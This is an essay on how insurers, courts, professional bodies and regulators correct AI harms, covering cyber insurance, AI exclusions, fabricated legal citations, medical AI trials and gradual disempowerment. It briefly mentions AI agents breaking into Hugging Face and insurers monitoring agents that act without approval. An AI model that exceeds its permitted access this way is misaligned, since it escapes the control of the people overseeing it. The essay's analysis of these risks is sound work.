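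The Hartford company's customers benefited almost at once, but everyone else waited decades for protection. Massachusetts passed its boiler law only after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905. In 1915, 49 years after the Hartford company opened, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first national boiler code with help from insurance engineers.

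Insurers sold the first cyber policies, which cover hacking and data breaches, in the late 1990s, and the market took about twenty years to mature. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, presents cyber insurance as a success because applicants must answer long questionnaires about their security and pay less if it is good. But many insurers did not require basic protections, such as a second proof of identity besides a password, until around 2020, after a wave of ransom attacks led to expensive claims.

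Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurance had largely failed as a regulator. As CSIS summarises their study, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and did not consistently enforce their requirements. By reimbursing ransoms, they may have financed the criminals. CSIS blames the failure on insurers having no shared record of incidents and lacking tools to check customers' security. It wants governments to help create both for AI. Better tools would help, but an insurer that demands an audit could still lose customers to one that doesn't.

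Boilers suited insurers better than software does. An inspector could see corrosion, the owner could repair it, and an explosion left little doubt about what had failed. One explosion did not cause hundreds of others across the country. Boilers also changed little in the months after they passed inspection.

### Why claims data goes stale

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often claims will occur and how much they will cost. AI makes both estimates difficult. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *AI Risk*, by Allianz, one of the world's largest insurers, reports few clearly confirmed AI losses so far, partly because AI's role in a loss is often impossible to prove. Slow lawsuits further delay the data insurers need.

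Even a complete record goes out of date when the product changes. Imagine an insurer that covers 500 firms, all using the same AI model, and renews their policies every January. The developer replaces the model each January and July. The insurer prices its 2029 policies using claims from 2027 and 2028, which involve four versions of the model. The new policies will cover the fifth and sixth versions, for which it has no claims data.

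If each of the four versions led to five claims, the insurer has 20 claims from two years. Assuming all versions are equally risky, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is between 6 and 15 claims a year. If it uses only the newest version's data because the older ones may carry different risks, it has five claims from six months, and the range widens to between 3 and 23 a year.

At $100,000 a claim and ten claims a year, each firm's premium would be $2,000 before expenses. If the fifth version is three times as dangerous as the others and the sixth is back to normal, the insurer pays 20 claims in 2029 instead of ten and loses $1 million. It raises its premiums in January 2030, six months after the dangerous version was replaced. Its customers then pay more because of a fault that no longer exists, and the increase comes too late to give anyone a reason to fix it.

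If claims arrive a year after the injury, then in January 2029 the insurer would have complete figures only for 2027, and the newest version it knew well would be the second. Real models can change faster than in this example, since OpenAI has been releasing a new version about every seven weeks.

Past claims remain useful where the risk comes from how a firm uses AI. For example, a rule that an employee must approve every large payment may prevent losses under several versions of a model. An insurer can also test each new version instead of waiting for claims. But according to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that developers' restrictions on access and outdated public tests left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

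### What insurers did about AI

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they usually covered losses it caused, although insurers had charged nothing extra for the risk. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from January 2026. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, describes three optional forms:

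| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes if the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its cover if a claimant merely alleges that AI was involved.

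The Verisk forms took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's release and seven months before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Insurers could act early because they needed only to suspect that AI would produce claims they had not priced, without proving that it had hurt anyone. By 10 July 2026, Verisk was drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But insurers used these exclusions to limit what they would pay and did not tell any firm what to fix.

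It is unclear how many policies contain the exclusions. Insurers file standard forms with state regulators, and CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state records of such filings by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. These figures come from a company that sells insurance, and a single insurer filing one form in every state would create about fifty records. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings on generative AI between January and late April.

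Regulators have seldom objected. The Information reported that they had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers, while the filing data in the Big "I" article show an approval rate of 41% and a refusal rate under 1%. The two samples differ, and many requests in the second were probably still pending.

Even an approved form may go unused. AIG, one of the insurers that filed, says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). A lawyer in the same article said there had been no leading court case on how to interpret the forms.

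### Does losing cover make firms more careful?

A firm that has to pay for its own mistakes has more reason to avoid them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* makes the hopeful case that insurers' retreat from covering AI could push companies towards stronger safety standards. A firm that can't insure a risky use of AI may even have to give it up if its customers insist on insured suppliers.

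This works only if the firm knows it has lost cover. A builder who used AI for one estimate may not find out until the insurer rejects a claim. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers may also narrow cover by changing definitions, which is harder to notice than a new exclusion. The firm must also have enough to lose. The firm with the clinic agent still has only $500,000 at stake, so losing its insurance would not make the $30,000 safeguard worth buying, and an injured patient could recover only a tenth of her losses.

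Most insurers were not measuring or pricing AI risk anyway, which weakens the opposing argument that exclusions remove the party that would have done so. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks, according to CSIS. Exclusions do remove the claims from which these insurers might have learned. Lam argues that without exclusions, some insurers would refuse to cover the customer at all, which would leave even less to learn from. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, called for a more nuanced approach because a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

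There is no good evidence yet that exclusions have changed how firms use AI. Exclusions are most likely to encourage care at large companies, which employ people to read their policies and have assets to protect. Small firms that lose cover probably also lose an adviser they could not otherwise afford.

### Insurance that covers AI

If specialist insurers take on the excluded risks and set conditions, exclusions could be the first step towards better regulation. CSIS cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in which more than 90% wanted cover for AI threats and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Existing policies differ in how closely the insurer examines the customer.

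| Insurer | What it offers | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed level | Agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer |
| AIUC | Up to $50 million of cover | Audits and tests against its own standard |
| Beazley | Cover that depends partly on how a firm manages AI | Asks set questions about AI governance |
| Testudo | Cover for lawsuits over generative AI | Promises no time-consuming audits |
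| Harbor | Planned cover for the risk left after monitoring | Plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs and block bad actions |

Harbor's plan, described in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), could make stale data less of a problem, because the insurer would learn from each blocked action without waiting for a claim. Testudo's promise appeals to buyers, but it suggests AI insurers may compete on convenience, as cyber insurers did.

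In November 2026, Cowbell started selling a policy for small American firms that use AI agents. The policy pays when an agent acts without required approval or fails to stay within set controls, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). The cover could make firms careless about those controls unless Cowbell checks them. But it should also produce claims records that show how the AI failed, which would be more useful than a general liability claim recorded only as a bodily injury.

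Nobody appears to have published evidence that insurance conditions such as audits reduce AI accidents. Fewer claims from audited firms would not prove this, since careful firms are more likely to seek an audit and pass. A better test would compare similar firms that applied shortly before and shortly after the insurer introduced the condition.

Insurers also have little influence over the companies that build the models. OpenAI reportedly has cover for AI risks of up to about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. An insurer can make a clinic supervise its chatbot or choose another one, but the clinic cannot retrain the model. After paying a claim, an insurer can often try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but OpenAI's standard business terms generally limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid over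 the previous twelve months.

A fault in a widely used model could also cause thousands of losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers cannot afford this, because they rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. Trout thinks insurers could do the most good by covering AI developers against catastrophes, since developers already lose customers over ordinary product accidents. He doubts that such cover will emerge unless governments require it.

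Insurers also cannot respond to harms that never lead to claims. If an employer's software wrongly rejected a thousand job applicants and none of them filed a claim, the employer would have a clean record, and its insurer might give it a discount.

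## How professional bodies respond

Professional bodies publish guidance, require training, decide who gets a licence, and discipline members who break the rules. Only a licensing body can stop a careless doctor from practising, though an insurer can charge a careless clinic more. Guidance can reach every member within weeks, but members can ignore it. A suspension is harder to ignore, but it usually comes after the harm and doesn't apply to anyone outside the profession.

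American lawyers answer to several bodies. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules and ethics opinions but cannot discipline anyone. State supreme courts license lawyers and punish misconduct, usually with the help of a state bar. A judge can also fine a lawyer for a misleading filing without waiting for the bar.

Invented citations are a good test of how fast professional bodies can correct an AI harm, because few other AI harms are as easy to detect and trace. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for court decisions supporting an argument may get one that does not exist, with a plausible name, court and page number. The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to check it and can do so in minutes. Existing rules let the judge punish the lawyer who cited it, and the ruling is usually public.

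### From the first penalty to new rules

The first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, took less than four months from brief to penalty. In March 2023 lawyers for a man suing the airline filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the decisions. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on 22 June.

Castel's attempt to correct the error briefly spread it. He attached one of the fake decisions to his order as a warning, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis at first included the decision's text, with links to other fake cases. Within days, both replaced the text with an image.

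The ABA published its guidance, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024, thirteen months after the penalty. It explains how lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards the court, apply to generative AI. Lawyers must check what a tool produces, but how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies for their firms.

Binding rules took longer. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026, 35 months after *Mata*, to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist. Texas gave preliminary approval to a similar rule that June, and California's state bar has proposed one but not yet adopted it, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. The delay mattered less than it would for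 most harms because lawyers already had a duty not to cite fake cases.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the fullest record of these cases. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. When Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, it had 2,184 entries worldwide, 1,492 of them American. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives yearly American totals from an earlier download.

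| Year | All US decisions, as of 27 July 2026 | US decisions involving lawyers, as of 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

Judges corrected individual filings while the number of such filings rose steeply. On an annual basis, decisions involving lawyers more than doubled again in 2026.

Recent growth is less clear. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that he was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). The database grew from 712 entries then to 2,203 on 19 October 2026, an average of about five a day. The yearly totals don't show this levelling off because most of the 2025 cases came late in the year.

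New cases may therefore have stopped accelerating around the end of 2025. If so, and if lawyers' use of AI kept growing, lawyers may have become more careful. But Charlotin said that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much", so the plateau may partly reflect how many decisions he can process. Westlaw and Lexis now label these decisions separately, and repeated counts of their labels would help settle the question.

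### Is the problem getting worse, or only more visible?

Some of the rise could come from better detection. Opposing lawyers have learned they can ask to be paid for the time they spend exposing fakes. Bloomberg Government reports that in an Illinois case, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the fakes.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that detection explains much. If people were simply looking harder, they should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a reasonable point but not a decisive one, because few people go back to check the citations in a closed case.

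The database also misses many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. A fake citation also goes unrecorded if nobody notices it or the judge ignores it.

People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%. A bar cannot suspend them, and they seldom read its guidance. Their numbers are also growing. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.3% before generative AI to 16.9% after. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that self-representation rose most in suits that need a lot of drafting. It did not rise in California small-claims courts, where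 a claim is a one-page form. This pattern is consistent with chatbots encouraging people to sue on their own, but does not prove that they did.

These people account for only part of the bar's difficulty, however. In Langham's figures, they made up 59% of American cases in 2025 and 61% in the first seven months of 2026, so cases involving lawyers grew almost as fast as theirs.

Newer models have not solved the problem of invented citations either. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight versions of ChatGPT on the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of theirs. The best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one fake at that GPT-4o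 version's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. The study covered only the default models for free users, and OpenAI has since replaced all of them.

Nobody appears to have published the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented material, which is the rate that matters most. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026, or about 880 a year at that pace. About 355,000 federal civil cases end each year, so a very rough estimate is that courts catch invented material in perhaps one case in 400, or one in 235 excluding the Florida district's earplug claims. The rate per filing must be far lower, because one case can involve dozens of filings, but the rate among AI-assisted filings could be much higher.

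Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) relays a proposal from Oliver Roberts that courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would give a better count of the cases judges punish. Estimating the underlying rate would also require checking a random sample of filings.

### Why penalties have not been enough

The heaviest penalties have grown. Lawyers in an Oregon case had to pay $110,204 in penalties and fees, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. But Vaquill found that the median amount was only $3,000 among the American decisions in which lawyers had to pay.

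Penalties have also become less common per case. Langham's figures show that courts imposed monetary sanctions in 19% of American cases in 2025 and 9% in the first seven months of 2026, although she describes a crackdown. Referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were still open, so those shares will rise. Even so, a lawyer deciding whether to check a brief may reasonably expect no more than a warning.

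Many of those lawyers are short of time and support. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Being caught did not always stop a lawyer from submitting another such filing. Courts criticised one family lawyer in four cases within 30 days. Pfefferkorn suggests every court could make lawyers declare that they understand the risk, and every state bar could require training on AI research tools. She expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file fake citations anyway.

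Training and fines don't change the software that invents the citations. The bar has no authority over OpenAI, or over legal publishers whose AI tools have produced errors in court filings. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues propose that chatbot companies build citation checks into their free products, and that courts screen documents when people file them. These checks would also help people without lawyers, whom the bar does not regulate.

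Their tests suggest that software can already find citations to cases that do not exist. It is less reliable at detecting when a real case does not support the lawyer's argument. Demir counts 933 matters in the database that involve this subtler error, so a tool that checked only whether cases exist would miss much of the problem.

### Medicine tests before use

No opposing lawyer checks a doctor's software, and a missed tumour may go undetected for years. Medicine therefore relies more on testing a tool before doctors use it widely.

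The Swedish mammography trial is the strongest example. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, AI software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

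The trial reported its results 57 months after the first woman joined. Most of that time was unavoidable, because researchers had to wait two years after each scan to learn which cancers it had missed. By then the manufacturer had released newer versions of the software, which the trial did not test.

The trial shows that radiologists can safely share the task of reading scans with AI, and a new version that detects cancer better will probably do at least as well. But if the new version scores scans differently, fewer women with cancer might score high enough for a second radiologist to read their scans. Researchers can check for this quickly by running the new software on the trial's stored scans, since they already know which women developed cancer. This check cannot show whether radiologists would trust the new version too much.

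Regulators have partly addressed the problem of changing software. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a manufacturer's planned changes to an AI device in advance, together with the tests each new version must pass. This shortens the wait for updates without letting the manufacturer decide what counts as safe.

Professional guidance covers the use of AI tools after a hospital buys them. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals assess AI tools for bias, train staff, monitor the tools' performance and report safety problems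 confidentially.

Hospitals can ignore this guidance without losing their accreditation. The Joint Commission could make the guidance a condition of accreditation, and hospitals would probably comply, because accreditation helps them qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Nobody appears to have shown yet that the guidance reduces errors. The guidance also depends on hospitals knowing which tools their doctors use, including chatbots on personal phones.

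### Should AI engineers need a licence?

Lawyers and doctors can lose their licences for misusing AI, but engineers don't need a licence to build it. In *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes requiring one for engineers who build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standardised training, show that they were competent and follow technical and ethical standards that the profession would write and enforce itself.

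Sharma's main example is the software that developers rushed out during the Covid-19 pandemic to help doctors diagnose and treat patients. Developers built hundreds of tools within months, and some went from design to use in four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none were ready for real patients. Under Sharma's proposal, such errors would be malpractice. She argues that governments lack the agility and expertise to prevent them without help, and that people who sue technology companies seldom win.

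A licence could also help an engineer refuse a dangerous order. A manager can replace one worried employee, but if every qualified engineer would risk her career by approving the product, the company has to fix it. That would correct the error at its source, which disciplining individual lawyers or doctors cannot do.

The oldest objection to licensing is that a profession needs settled knowledge first. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it considered this premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The objection is weak for the pandemic tools, whose developers broke well-known rules of testing, but much stronger for chatbots, because there is no known method that reliably stops them from ever encouraging self-harm.

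Experience with voluntary licensing is discouraging. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. But few software engineers needed a licence to work, so a compulsory scheme might work better. It would have to avoid the exemption that most states give to engineers employed by manufacturers, or the people who design a company's products could keep working unlicensed.

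Professions can also use licensing to keep out competitors. North Carolina's dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from competition law. An AI board staffed by engineers from the largest companies might similarly write standards that small developers could not afford to meet. Public members and government supervision would reduce this risk, but they would also bring back some of the delay that Sharma hopes to avoid.

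Boards may also struggle to decide whom to discipline. Hundreds of people contribute to a large model, their managers decide when to release it, and AI now generates much of the code. A board could require one licensed engineer to sign off on each release, as engineers do for bridges. But lawyers already sign every brief, and hundreds have still filed citations they never checked.

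## Which harms can wait for slow correction

Institutions often need years to correct the source of an AI harm. This delay can be tolerable when the victims can be compensated later, which is impossible for people killed in an attack. For example, if a bank's software wrongly refuses 500 loans a year and the bank keeps its records, the bank can find all 2,500 applicants after five years and pay them.

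Five questions help to tell which harms can wait:

1. Can people see the harm when it happens?
2. Can they trace it to a cause?
3. Can anyone undo it or compensate the victims?
4. Does it grow while it goes uncorrected?
5. Could one event be too large to learn from?

Institutions cannot correct a harm until someone notices it and traces its source, so waiting makes sense only if someone is looking. Where compensation is possible, victims can recover much of what they lost even if correction comes late. The faster a harm grows, the more damage each month of delay adds. If the first error might not be survivable, that outweighs every other consideration, because slow correction depends on surviving the error and applying the lesson to the next case.

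| Harm | Visible? | Traceable? | Can anyone undo or compensate it? | Growing? | Too large to learn from? | Can correction be slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Yes, if the other side checks | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot linked to self-harm | Deaths are, conversations often are not | Disputed, though chat logs help | No | Exposure is, but harm per use has fallen | No | Courts can be slow, but the company cannot |
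| Biased lending | Only to someone who compares many applications | Yes, with the lender's records | Mostly, with money | Yes, if more lenders adopt the model | No | Yes, if somebody audits |
| Job loss in one occupation | Yes, after a lag | Hard to separate from other causes | Partly | Until the occupation has shrunk | No | Rules can wait, but income support cannot |
| AI-assisted mass-casualty attack | Often only once it happens | AI's part may be hard to prove | No | Yes, as capable models spread | Yes | No |

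Whether a harm can wait can depend on which institution is correcting it. Nobody can undo a suicide, but a company can learn from one and change its chatbot within weeks. Judges take years to decide whether the chatbot is legally a product. A translator who has lost her clients needs an income now, whatever legislators eventually decide about translation software.

Biased lending can wait for new law mainly because existing law forbids it. American lenders must tell a rejected applicant their main reasons, but she cannot see how they treated similar applicants of another race. Delay can also make the bias worse. Someone who never gets a loan cannot build a record of repaying one, so the next model may give her a low score too.

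### The case for waiting

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic argument for learning from mistakes. He opened the book, as quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, by contrasting "trial and error" with "trial without error", which allows no trial until somebody has shown that it is safe. People discover many dangers, and many ways of reducing them, only by trying things, so a society that forbids risky trials also loses inventions that would have made it safer. Wildavsky usually preferred *resilience*, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it, to *anticipation*, the attempt to predict and prevent harm.

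Suppose a country fears a hundred disasters, two of which will happen. It can afford either to prevent any ten of them or to build emergency services that halve the damage from any disaster. If it cannot tell which two will happen, preventing ten will avert 0.2 disasters on average, while the emergency services will do as much good as averting one. Prevention is better only if forecasters are good or if one of the disasters would also destroy the emergency services.

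Safety rules can also cause deaths by making people poorer, since richer people can afford better food and more visits to the doctor. In *Risks in the Modern World*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, adopts Wildavsky's test that a rule must prevent more deaths than it causes.

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Early rules rest on guesses about which features of a technology are dangerous. California's vetoed 2024 bill and New York's RAISE Act treated the computing power used in training as a sign of risk. Dickinson and Frazier object that many more models than legislators intended will soon cross such thresholds, and that computing power may be a poor guide to harm. Bengio and colleagues have the opposite worry, that capable models may stay below the thresholds, but it supports the same conclusion.

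Early rules can also make designs hard to change. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that a law may label all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" although the tasks in each field differ enormously. In hiring, for example, software that decides who gets a job can ruin a career, but turning a scanned CV into text is fairly harmless. A firm that has built its products around such a category has a reason to defend it.

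Large companies may benefit most from strict rules because they can afford to comply. *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) gives the example of American drones, which operators must keep in sight unless they get a waiver. Amazon can afford the approval process more easily than a start-up can. Chisholm also thinks regulators are biased towards caution, because Congress holds hearings when a drug they approved kills someone, while nobody can name the patients a delayed drug would have saved.

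Mistaken rules can last for decades. In 1975 California adopted a flammability test for furniture that effectively became a national standard. Manufacturers met it with flame retardants whose health harms people understood only later, and California did not replace the test until 2013. Correcting the rule took 38 years, almost four times the median for withdrawn drugs launched after 1960. Dickinson and Frazier would accept statutes that expire unless legislators renew them, take effect only when an agency can enforce them, and require a review of their effects. But they doubt that politicians have the patience to write such laws.

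Courts can already apply existing law to AI harms. Chisholm mentions a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada negligent in 2024 over a refund policy its chatbot had invented. Dickinson and Frazier add that defamation law does not depend on whether a human wrote the false statement. When a complex system makes fault hard to prove, courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. Because courts decide one dispute at a time, they also commit themselves to less than a legislature does.

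This is a strong case for leaving invented citations to judges, and a reasonable one for relying on fair-lending law while auditors check the lenders. It overstates how hard early statutes are to change, since the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI six days before they would have started. It is also weakest for the largest harms, because the threat of a lawsuit will not deter somebody planning mass murder, and no AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. But Chisholm would accept a rule made before anyone is hurt if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to it.

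### Did the world over-correct on nuclear power?

Chisholm's highest-stakes example is nuclear power. It is among the safest energy sources per unit of electricity, so he argues that overregulating it prolongs the use of fossil fuels, which are more harmful.

*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* reports that growth in the number of nuclear plants slowed worldwide after the 1986 accident, mainly because construction took longer in democracies. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) quotes the study's estimates that the accident led to 389 fewer plants, and that people in democracies lost more than 318 million years of life to the air pollution this caused. According to the post, the study's method of converting pollution into lost years gives high estimates, but the slowdown still caused many deaths. Any such estimate also depends on how many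 plants countries would have built without the accident.

The delays also kept older, less safe plants running, and the same could happen with AI models. GPT-5 gave far fewer undesired replies about self-harm than the model it replaced, so a rule that delayed all new models by a year would have kept people using the older one.

But safety rules may not be the main cause of the slowdown. It was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which is the study's evidence that energy groups influenced the decisions. An accident gave the industry's rivals an opportunity to lobby against it, so some of what looks like excessive caution may have been the result of lobbying.

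The cause of rising nuclear construction costs in the United States is a separate dispute. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* describes an analysis of 50 years of construction data, which found that changes in safety regulation explained some of the excess cost but not all of it. Later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, although engineers would expect them to cost less. Pielke replies in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American policy must have caused the increases, because several other countries avoided them. The two accounts are compatible, because policy includes how a country organises construction as well as how strictly it regulates safety.

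The history of nuclear power shows that a society can react too strongly to an accident and that the people harmed by its caution may go unnoticed, but it is much weaker evidence that regulators should have waited for more accidents before writing rules. Wildavsky himself did not consider one accident decisive. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania began, he denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

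### Surviving the error

Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can still change course. Wildavsky accepted the first condition, agreeing in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already considered a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. People would then have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". The argument about AI is therefore partly about how many of its harms fit that description.

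A long safe period is poor evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen. If ten years pass without an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack, and the risk was the same each year, that risk could still have been as high as 26% a year at the usual 95% confidence level. Waiting for experience to show that the risk is real would mean waiting until many people had died.

Slow adoption gives no protection against attackers, because they do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI spreads slowly, concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They still oppose restricting who can obtain capable models, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Such restrictions would grow more intrusive as training became cheaper, and one breakthrough or leak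 could defeat them.

Instead they want governments to make attacks harder to carry out. A would-be bioterrorist who gets advice from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. Hospitals and power grids can use AI to find their own security flaws before attackers do.

All of this has to happen before the attack, so resilience in this sense is not the same as waiting. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little of it, because it requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to pay. This seriously weakens their position, because defences protect people only if someone builds them. Even a few months' delay in releasing a dangerous model could help if defenders used the time. They accept something close to this when they say that well-run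 testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare.

### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most institutions could lose the time they need for trial and error, because the amount of research done by AI could grow very fast. They estimate that the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Companies could therefore run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

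If AI ever did as much research as all human scientists combined, a year later it would be doing 25 times as much, and total research effort would have grown about 13-fold. Discoveries would not rise in proportion, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. They still think a century's worth of progress would likely fit into less than a decade.

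To show how that would affect decisions, they imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States drops an atomic bomb three months after starting the project to build one, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier. At ten times the speed, a 36-month correction loop would span 30 years' worth of technological change.

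MacAskill and Moorhouse think most preparation for nanotechnology can wait until better AI can help with it. They are more concerned about opportunities that disappear. For example, while neither the United States nor China knows which of them will build the most powerful AI, each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the benefits to a one-in-five chance of taking everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. The Collingridge dilemma would then become much worse, because it might be too late to change course before anyone understood the harm.

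Critics of this argument can point to the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which would slow the use of inventions even if AI produced them quickly. The same AI could also help regulators and judges think faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, but elections, negotiations and human understanding would still take time. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes faster AI research look more plausible. But the forecast of a compressed century requires medicine, weapons and manufacturing to speed up as much, and the finding does not show that they will.

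### Losing the power to correct

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger, which they call *gradual disempowerment*, that can arise without any sudden acceleration. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because these systems depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so people can put pressure on both by voting, striking or buying from somebody else.

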